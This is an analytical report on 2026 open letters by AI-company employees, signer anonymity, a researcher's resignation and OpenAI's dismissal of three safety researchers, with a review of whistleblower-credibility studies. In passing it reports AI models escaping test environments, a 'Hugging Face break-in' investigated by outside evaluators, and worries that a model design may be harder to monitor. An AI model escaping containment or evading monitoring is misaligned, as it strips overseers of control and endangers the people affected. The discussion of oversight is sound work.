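Axios reported that more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI had signed by 5:30 p.m. Pacific time on 26 February. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* gave slightly later figures of 175 and nearly 50. Engadget then reported over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, with roughly half the signers giving their names. Beatrice Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) reported that the total had reached nearly 900 by 10 March. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* put it at almost a thousand.

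Almost all the early growth came from Google, but a larger share of OpenAI's employees signed. OpenAI's 50 or so signers were at least 0.5% of a workforce that Axios put at fewer than 10,000, while Google's 400 were about 0.2% of nearly 200,000.

OpenAI at first seemed to agree with the signers. Sam Altman told staff on the Friday that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to a memo that Engadget describes. He also told CNBC he did not think the Pentagon should threaten AI companies with the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. But within hours after Anthropic's negotiations collapsed, OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, "seemingly agreeing to terms Anthropic had rejected", in Nolan's words. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal. She said that surveillance without judicial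 oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

Google signed a classified contract in April, just after a further staff letter against it.

The letter thus failed to win its main demand at either company. Altman's memo is poor evidence that the signatures changed anything, because he had his own reasons to take Anthropic's side in public that day and because of the deal that followed. The signers were right about the danger they had described. The Pentagon got agreements from both companies even though each could see that the other's staff objected.

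In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuits against the government. They argued that blacklisting the company would damage American competitiveness in AI. They signed under their own names, in a personal capacity. Fear may partly explain why they were so few compared with the 900, but the brief also came within hours of the lawsuits, which left little time to collect signatures.

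### Who left their names off *Pacing the Frontier*

The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), went online on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the letter asks the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

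Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reports in *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) that the signers passed an identity check. An unnamed signer appears on the list as "Anonymous" with an employer but no job title.

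A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved the list on the first day as *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. It had 1,134 signers, of whom 867 gave names and 267 did not. Counting the unnamed lines by employer gives these shares:

| Employer | Signers | Unnamed | Share unnamed | Company's public position that week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% | Endorsed the letter |
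| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% | Endorsed the letter |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% | No official comment at first |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% | Chief executive attacked rivals' talk of doom |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% | – |
| All | 1,134 | 267 | 24% | – |

Google's signers were about twice as likely as OpenAI's to withhold their names. This may be because OpenAI had publicly backed the text and Google had not, though the other rows of the table do not fit that explanation well. Meta's staff had the most reason to be nervous, because Mark Zuckerberg criticised rival companies' discourse that same day as "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Yet only 11 of Meta's 62 signers stayed anonymous. Meta's numbers are small, however, and the table does not include any employees who were too afraid to sign.

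At Anthropic, 128 people anonymously signed a letter that their chief executive had also signed. Fear of their employer can hardly explain most of those decisions to stay anonymous. Some people dislike appearing on public lists, and others worry about online abuse or what a future employer will think.

Comparing the two letters at Google is more informative. Engadget's figures for February do not break down anonymity by employer, but about half of the 450 signers were unnamed and almost 400 were from Google. The unnamed share among Google's signers must therefore have been between about 43% and 57%, depending on how many OpenAI signers withheld their names. In July the share at Google was 35%. This difference is what one would expect if staff are more likely to withhold their names when asking their own company to give something up, but it is not proof, because the signers were partly different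 people.

Not every signer counted as "named" gives a full real name. A few appear under a single name, which colleagues might recognise but strangers would not. One well-known OpenAI employee is listed as "Roon", his social media pseudonym. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Roon said he had signed with his real name and the organisers had thought the pseudonym was cooler.

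Verification mattered less for *Pacing the Frontier* in July than it had for *We Will Not Be Divided* in February. Without unnamed signatures, the February letter would have lost about half its total, while the July letter would still have had 867 names, including several chief scientists, and much the same headlines. If one in ten of the July letter's unnamed signatures were fake, its total would be too high by about 27.

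Signing by name carries a longer-lasting risk than signing anonymously, because a public list is easy to copy. The copy saved on GitHub would still show a signer's name even if they later asked the organisers to remove it.

### Signers as a share of staff

The list kept growing slowly for some days. Mowshowitz reports 1,224 signers the day after the launch, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports 1,324 on 2 August. By then Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, a co-founder of OpenAI, had signed.

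On the first evening, the AI researcher Andrew Trask estimated what share of each workforce had signed. His figures, which Mowshowitz reproduces, were 546 of 5,567 people at Anthropic (9.8%), 350 of 10,473 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 of 10,219 at Google DeepMind (1.9%), or about 4% overall. Trask took the workforce numbers from LinkedIn, so they include people who have left without updating their profiles and omit employees who have no profile.

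The Google figure has a bigger flaw. Trask divided the 199 signers by DeepMind's staff alone, but the list does not separate DeepMind from the rest of Google, and it includes people such as a security executive at Google Cloud. The 199 signers are about 0.1% of Alphabet's roughly 190,000 employees. The share of DeepMind staff who signed is probably lower than Trask's figure, and could be higher only if LinkedIn overstates DeepMind's size.

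Trask also counted signers by searching the web page for each company's name, which counts a signer twice if the name appears in both their job title and their employer. The copy of the page saved that day lists 13 fewer people at Anthropic and 20 fewer at OpenAI than Trask counted. Late signatures could explain some of the difference, which changes the percentages very little.

Even at Anthropic, about nine in ten employees did not sign. Some would have disagreed with the letter, and others may not have heard of it in time. Mowshowitz points out that organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, and that far more than 4% of the biggest names signed. The letter is better evidence of what leading researchers think than of what ordinary employees think.

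### When the chief executive signs too

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter along with several of the company's co-founders. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind also signed. Anthropic announced that it supported the letter. OpenAI said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. About three quarters of the first day's signers worked for Anthropic or OpenAI.

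On 29 July Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. One of the employers therefore had a say in what its employees asked for, though helping with the wording would not necessarily have given OpenAI access to the unnamed signers' identities.

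This made signing much safer, because a company can hardly punish someone for supporting a text that it helped write and then endorsed. In June 2024, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the right-to-warn letter stayed anonymous. In July 2026, 272 people at OpenAI put their names to a letter about the dangers of AI. The 2024 signers had asked OpenAI to give up powers over its staff, whereas the 2026 signers asked it for nothing. The 2026 signers' safety depended more on the company's goodwill than on any law, and they were protected only for signing the letter. In October, OpenAI dismissed two of the named signers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni.

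Lower risk makes each signature less informative. When employees sign against their company's wishes, readers learn that they care enough to risk their careers. When the chief executive has already signed, an employee's signature may express deep worry, mild agreement or a wish to fit in, and readers can't tell which. *Pacing the Frontier* is therefore close to useless as a measure of dissent within OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta is the exception. Zuckerberg told the *New York Times* that controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values", but his chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, wrote beside his own signature that AI was progressing at a rate society might not be ready for.

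Agreement at every level of a company is arguably stronger evidence than dissent. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune that such a consensus among bitter rivals was "a warning that we really ought to pay attention to" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Mowshowitz thought the letter showed unmistakably that many employees expect automated research to accelerate soon and are terrified of what may follow. A company can dismiss a protest by junior staff by saying they do not see the whole picture, as Facebook did with Frances Haugen, but it cannot say that about its own chief scientist. Executives also went against their financial interest in moving fast when they admitted that speed may become dangerous.

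Critics dispute this last step. The Next Web collected their objections, including a suspicion that leading companies want rules that would hold back smaller competitors. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied to the signers, "It is their company. They could just stop." The signers answer that any company that stopped alone would lose ground to less careful rivals. That is probably true, but it is also convenient for an executive to believe. The request is more reasonable coming from an engineer at Anthropic, who cannot set the company's pace, than from Amodei, who partly can.

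Endorsing a letter also requires little of a company. Willison records that OpenAI added its name to an industry letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in the same period that it backed *Pacing the Frontier*. A company can consistently support both, but open-weight models are among the hardest to slow down once they are public, and neither letter committed OpenAI to doing anything by a particular date.

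On balance, the executives' signatures strengthen the claim that people inside the companies think automated AI research is near. The signers may agree because the same few hundred researchers have spent thousands of hours talking privately with one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgements would be. Outsiders still learn more from it than they could have from a letter signed only by discontented employees.

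### A request broad enough for everyone

The signers named no agency, treaty, budget or deadline. They did not define the "tools" they wanted or suggest how to decide when to use them. They did not ask any company to slow down now, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that they did not want a pause. Nolan called the language "notably careful and slightly vague". The statement mentions no event or record that an outsider could check to disprove it.

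This helped people with very different opinions to sign. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called the right-to-warn letter "obviously crazy", is on the list, and so is Neel Nanda, who signed that letter. In the comments that 70 signers added on the first day, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow down the race in order to survive. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought that an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban might soon be needed. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that trying to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet. Grace Atwood, also of Anthropic, wanted the industry to shift its efforts to safety research without slowing research overall. Lauren Deason of Meta supported the effort but wrote that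 people needed "much more clarity" about what pacing meant.

A government official who read only the statement would not know which of these policies the signers wanted. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". He thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that occasionally break out and hack another company, while many signers meant machines that could replace humanity. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it. Nobody, he added, would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring.

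Mowshowitz conceded that the ambiguity was deliberate and defended it. In his view, the drafters had gone about as far as they could without losing important signatures. They asked only for the option to slow down, so people who did not think the time had come could still sign. They also left the worst dangers unstated, which avoided a quarrel over how likely those are. He may well be right about the trade-off, but the ambiguity also made the letter less meaningful, because a thousand people can agree on a sentence with several readings without agreeing on a policy.

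Some of the comments are better testimony than the statement itself. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the early stage of training Anthropic's models, wrote that the models do more of the team's work each month, including designing and analysing experiments. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, wrote that a year earlier he had written his own code, and that he now gives high-level instructions to Claude, the company's AI model. These are first-hand observations by people whose jobs readers can look up, and they would have been much weaker evidence if signed "Anonymous — Anthropic".

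John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote next to his signature that he would like AI companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government became involved. On 3 September, the lead sponsors of three state laws backed a similar idea in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published by the New York State Assembly, which asked the companies themselves to set up a pacing framework at once. Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that by 12 September Altman and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's call to slow AI development. The heads of the two companies that employed most of the letter's signers were then publicly asking for more than the signers had, less than seven weeks after the letter.

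## Named researchers who left Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned within days of chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All four have since spoken under their own names, Coxon by choice and the others only after anonymous sources had identified them to a newspaper.

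### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced on X around 8 September 2026 (reports differ on the day) that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

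He criticized the two companies for different reasons. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff did understand the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He asked other researchers to consider calling for different conditions instead of just carrying on with their work.

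Neither report mentions any internal documents. Coxon gave his opinion of two workplaces and a forecast about a technology, so his posts were closer to the right-to-warn letter than to Frances Haugen's disclosure. Readers could confirm that he had held the jobs, but could not check what his former colleagues had internalised.

He reached a large audience despite the lack of detail. The Associated Press reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) instead reports more than 100 million views over several days, which is more believable because one person can view a post many times.

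Two senior people still at Anthropic backed part of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, stressed that he was not speaking for the company. He wrote that the more senior employees are, the more worried they are, and that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

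These replies gave Coxon some of the support that Haugen had got from documents. Anthropic could hardly deny that its staff feared extinction when its head of alignment science had just said so in public. But Hubinger and Marks mainly confirmed what people at the company believe. Their posts, as Nolan quotes them, do not repeat Coxon's charge that Anthropic is acting irresponsibly. Someone can accept a 10% risk of extinction and still think a careful company should stay in the race.

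Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment. It had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". The closest response from its leadership was Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, which was not an admission that Anthropic itself had been reckless.

Coxon probably deserves some credit for the timing of that call. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk after his post, and the chief executives' statements then added to that attention. But the pressure had been building all summer. Both companies had disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments, and more than a thousand AI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. On the Sunday before Coxon resigned, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had also written in favour of voluntary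 steps to slow development.

Politicians also reacted quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The News International credits Coxon with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same bill. By the end of the month, however, Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled.

Coxon's legal exposure was fairly low because he resigned and, as far as anyone has reported, took no records. The financial cost may have been high. Nolan reported that Anthropic was aiming to list its shares as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. It is not public whether Coxon gave up unvested equity.

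### Coxon's testimony in New York

On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council, which was considering ten bills to regulate AI. The other two researchers at the hearing were Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. Since Coxon was the only one of the three who had worked at Anthropic, he is almost certainly the "Anthropic whistleblower" in the title of a CBS News video about testimony on AI.

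The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Julie Menin, the council's speaker, had asked Coxon to appear. According to Stan's *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (2026), he came voluntarily and in person, while Kokotajlo and Turner testified remotely under subpoena. A subpoena can help former employees because a company has more difficulty objecting to testimony compelled by law, and Coxon did not have that protection.

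He told the council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. He also said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. The second claim is more useful to a legislator because the companies keep records of code reviews that an investigator could request.

Staff representing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also testified. Menin asked each of them to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophe. WGAU's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that she did not know and did not think it mattered whether the figure was 1%, 10% or 20%. According to Stan, none of the four could give a figure. Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, had published his own estimate in a personal post a month earlier, so the council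 could learn more about this from his post than from the company's official witness.

Menin called the three researchers whistleblowers. "Whistleblowers are why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI," she said in a statement quoted in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026). That gives them too much credit, because AI companies and well-known scientists had discussed those dangers publicly for years. Coxon mainly made familiar warnings harder to ignore by quitting the company that presents itself as the most concerned about safety. He did not report a breach of any law or reveal a hidden event.

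### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The first version of the article did not name them. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the newspaper later added their names based on anonymous sources. The three say they did not give the news to the media and would much rather have avoided public attention.

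Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR, the testing group that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Both also studied monitorability, which is whether people can still follow a model's written reasoning closely enough to catch it misbehaving. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

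In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it had fired of "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". A week later, the researchers published their letter to the company's oversight bodies, and each posted a short explanation on X. OpenAI replied the next morning that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called the violations a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

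OpenAI has made the same general accusation against all three and has not publicly said what each of them did. The researchers' own accounts differ from person to person:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies that existed at the time |
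| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and opened a sensitive message by accident |
| Balesni | Not given in the letter | He was working on commitments between AI companies, with the knowledge of directors and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

Korbak says that OpenAI gave him the reason only verbally. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that the head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and a number of violations, but it did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation, so even the subject of the complaint against Korbak is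 in dispute.

Korbak's defence depends on how settled OpenAI's rules were. Korbak and colleagues write that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its policies in real time, while OpenAI says the policies were clear. Both could be partly right, since a company can have a clear general rule about confidential information but no settled practice for an outside auditor who needs some of it. The dated text of the policies would help considerably to settle this, but OpenAI has not published it.

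Wang's account is the easiest to check. She says that the executive's messages appeared in her inbox with nothing to distinguish them from her own, that she told the executive within minutes of opening the sensitive one, and that she then asked IT again to remove her access. If she is right, OpenAI should have records of that message and both IT requests. The company could say if no such records exist without revealing any secrets. Its first statement mentioned "accessing" information as well as handling it, which fits a complaint about the email account.

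Balesni's explanation is harder to assess because it depends on what he left in the materials he shared. He says he kept his managers informed and acted within the company's norms. But an employer may still consider material confidential after a researcher has edited it and judged it safe to share. He said on X that, in his view, OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. That is an inference about what executives were thinking, and he has published nothing that would establish it.

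### Suspected leaks and disappearing messages

Press reports have supplied most of the detail missing from OpenAI's statements. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information in question concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Later in October, several outlets reported that OpenAI had looked at the researchers' personal phones. Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI found they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes the suspected leak as one of model designs.

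Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. A person passing on secrets would want to use them, but so would many people who dislike leaving private conversations on a phone. They also make the dispute hard to resolve, because if the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to show whether there was a leak. The House Democrats who later took up the case note that the researchers deny ever sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

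OpenAI had let in Greenblatt's employer, Redwood Research, along with METR, for six days after the Hugging Face break-in. This makes contact with him less surprising, but it does not show that OpenAI had approved private chats or the subjects they covered.

In their letter of 8 October, the researchers do not mention Signal or Greenblatt, but respond to two other rumours. The first is that they were behind a September article in *The Information*, a technology news site, about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that might make the model harder to monitor. They deny being the source, say they do not know who was, and say they had no motive because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree limits on such designs. This is plausible, but it does not address the separate suspicion about Greenblatt, since someone who would never talk to a reporter might still discuss work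 with another safety researcher. The second rumour concerns a memo written for the board, and the researchers call this rumour a mistaken assumption that OpenAI never raised with them.

Korbak and Balesni had both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but neither side has given this as a reason for the dismissals. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI signers, and the company had endorsed the text, so dismissing two of them for signing would have made little sense.

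### Whether they were whistleblowers

Soon after the first report, Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote on X that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. The three researchers do not use that word in their letter, and their defence does not fit it well. Whistleblowers usually say they disclosed something because the public or the authorities needed to know. Korbak and Balesni say they were doing the work OpenAI had given them, and Wang says she opened an email by mistake.

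The researchers' legal position looks weak if OpenAI dismissed them for contact with outside safety groups. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knew of no law that protects disclosure to a private safety organisation and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He did not know what the researchers had shared, so he did not conclude that OpenAI had been right to dismiss them.

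They might have a stronger claim under California's SB 53, based on what they said inside OpenAI. Balesni says he was discussing monitorability with board members and senior executives, but the letter describes those conversations as cooperation, not as reports of a danger or a broken rule. As far as press reports show, none of the three had announced a lawsuit by the end of October.

Wang wrote that they were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". She did not say whom she meant, but an obvious precedent is OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. Woo and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company dismissed a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks at the same time, and that it was unclear what either man had leaked. In both years OpenAI cited the handling of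 information and gave the public few details, and at least one of the people it dismissed suspected another motive. This pattern is a reason to ask OpenAI for evidence, but it does not show that the accusations were false, because a company with valuable secrets will sometimes have real leaks.

### What being named cost and gained them

Unlike the collective letters, the researchers' letter is full of specific details, mostly because of its subject. The researchers were describing their own jobs, requests and mistakes, which they could do without revealing how OpenAI's models work. They also had specific rumours to answer. The letter is much more general about the company's technology. They write that the monitorability of the most advanced models is getting worse, but they give no test results and quote Pachocki's public statements in support. Confidentiality agreements may explain this,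 and people accused of mishandling secrets had good reason to be careful.

The researchers attached no emails, policies or messages, so readers have only their word. But because they gave their names, it is easier to hold them to what they said. Wang, for example, described a sequence of events that an executive and an IT department could contradict. OpenAI runs much less risk of being contradicted, because it did not specify the "violations" it alleged.

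The harm to them goes beyond lost salaries. Companies in their field have to trust outsiders and new recruits with sensitive information, and their former employer has publicly accused them of breaking its trust. An employee dismissed quietly could have looked for another job without this accusation appearing in searches for their name. They did not choose this publicity, and staying silent could not undo it once the *Journal* had named them.

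By using their names, the researchers gained the ability to reply. They could point to years of published work and to jobs that reporters could confirm, and the press covered their letter within a day. OpenAI then had to defend the dismissals in public. It still gave no specific reasons, but it said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns, a claim that later documents could support or contradict.

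### Fear among colleagues and the letter from Congress

The researchers' main complaint is that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI has communicated about them, have made former colleagues who remain at the company afraid to speak and to work with outsiders in ways that were normal until then. Wang wrote more bluntly on X, "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next".

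The evidence for this chilling effect is thin. It comes from three people with a grievance, and they identify no colleague who has dropped a project or kept quiet about a danger. But frightened employees rarely say so on the record, so the lack of witnesses is weak evidence either way. The effect is plausible, because a researcher who saw Korbak lose his job without knowing exactly why would probably be more careful about calling METR, even if OpenAI had a good reason that it has not published.

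They therefore asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked it not to use their dismissal as an excuse to reduce METR's access, and to keep Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Nolan thought the dismissals awkward because OpenAI was punishing unapproved sharing with safety groups just as AI companies were beginning to invite such groups in. OpenAI could set clear rules without conceding anything about the three dismissals.

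On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman, describing the three as "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had fired for sharing information with an outside safety group. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom and why it justified dismissal, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep a pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent oversight was in place. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November.

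Citing the *New York Times*, the lawmakers also wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar. This charge is more serious than anything in the researchers' own letter, and it concerns warnings given inside the company, which the law protects better than conversations with outside groups.

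On the day of the letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. That is relevant to the technical problem but not to the questions about its staff. OpenAI was free to ignore the lawmakers' letter, which had no legal force. California's attorney general had more power to demand answers, and had issued the company an investigative subpoena in the week of the dismissals as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks from its models.

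## What research finds about named, anonymous and repeated reports

The main cases cannot show how much a name matters by itself. Frances Haugen gave her name, unlike the anonymous signers at Google, but she also had documents, lawyers and a different complaint. Researchers can isolate the effect of a name by giving people the same allegation and changing only its source. Most of their work concerns accounting fraud and company hotlines, where allegations are common and someone eventually decides whether they are true.

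### The same allegation with and without a name

One of the best-known experiments on this question is unusable. In *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats*, Hunton and Rose (2011) reported that 83 experienced members of audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts, had judged an allegation of false financial reporting by executives. Some participants read that the allegation came through an anonymous channel, and others read that it did not. The directors supposedly found the anonymous version less credible and committed fewer resources to investigating it.

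The journal retracted the paper in 2015 at the request of Jacob Rose, who co-wrote it with James Hunton. Hunton had generated the data and did not provide evidence that they were valid, according to the notice quoted in Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015). His university had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge. The notice contains no finding that he invented these data too, but nobody can confirm them, so the experiment is not evidence for either side. Publishers retracted more than 30 of Hunton's papers that year, and the damage extends to later papers that relied on them, according to *Self-regulation of the academic accounting literature*.

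In *The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source*, Guthrie (2008) adapted the case from an earlier version of Hunton's study but collected new data. The participants were 47 chief audit executives, who run companies' internal audit departments, and 47 deputies. Each read one of four versions of an allegation about false financial reporting, then rated its credibility and decided how much to spend investigating it. Participants rated the anonymous report less credible than the named one, but the amounts they would spend did not differ significantly. Their comments afterwards suggest they deliberately set their doubts aside and meant to investigate fully.

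That result is encouraging for anonymous whistleblowers, but only about 24 people read each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in spending. Auditors also know how they are supposed to respond to an allegation, and they could promise to investigate a fictional one without having to do the work.

Guthrie also varied how the culprits carried out the fraud. The auditors were more sceptical of the report when the culprits had exploited a serious weakness in controls that the company had already evaluated than when they had bypassed the controls. In the first case the auditors felt more responsible, because believing the report meant accepting that their own department might have missed something. An executive warned about a launch he or she had approved is in a similar position.

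*Chief Audit Executives’ Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012), the journal article that grew out of this work, describes 79 participants and again finds anonymous reports "significantly less credible". In statistics, a significant gap is one that is unlikely to be due to chance, but it can still be small. Because the article builds on the dissertation, the two are not independent confirmations.

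One reason to distrust anonymous whistleblowers is that nobody can ask them questions. *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (Young, Courtney and colleagues, 2020) tested this by showing investigators simulated exchanges with a whistleblower. When the whistleblower could only send a report, investigators found an anonymous one less credible than an identified one. When the two sides could exchange messages, the difference was no longer statistically detectable, which makes sense, though a small difference may still exist. Investigators allocated similar amounts to anonymous and identified reports, as Guthrie's auditors had. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, was one of the study's supporters.

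Anonymous reporters also differ in whether they can answer questions. The unnamed insiders who complained to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts could answer them through their lawyers, and someone who reports through the EU's online tool can answer them too. An anonymous signer of a public letter usually cannot. Even if someone has verified that the signer works at the company, readers still have no way to ask what the signer saw.

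### How often companies confirm anonymous reports

Outside the laboratory, the largest body of data comes from NAVEX, which sells hotline and case-management systems. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The median organisation at least partly confirmed 50% of named allegations and 34% of anonymous ones. These rates leave out cases that ended with too little information to decide. If anonymous reports end that way more often, which seems likely, the gap across all reports is wider.

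Even so, a company that ignored anonymous reports would miss many allegations it could have confirmed. At the median organisation, 55% of reports are anonymous. If a company with these median rates investigated 100 allegations to a conclusion, it would confirm about 19 of the 55 anonymous ones and 22 or 23 of the 45 named ones. Nearly half of the confirmed allegations would therefore come from anonymous reporters.

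It is tempting to read the gap between 50% and 34% as the price of withholding a name, but people withhold their names for different kinds of complaint. Only 8% of reports about data privacy were anonymous, and companies confirmed 74% of allegations in that category. For discrimination, which is much harder to prove from records, 40% were anonymous and companies confirmed 32%. The way a report arrives matters as well:

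| How the report arrived | Anonymous (median) | Confirmed (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Web form | 71% | 39% |
| Telephone hotline | 50% | 33% |
| Other, generally in person | 3% | 60% |

Companies most often confirm reports made in person, which are almost never anonymous. But anonymity can't fully explain the differences in confirmation, because companies confirm more of the reports made through web forms than through telephone hotlines, even though web forms attract more anonymous reports.

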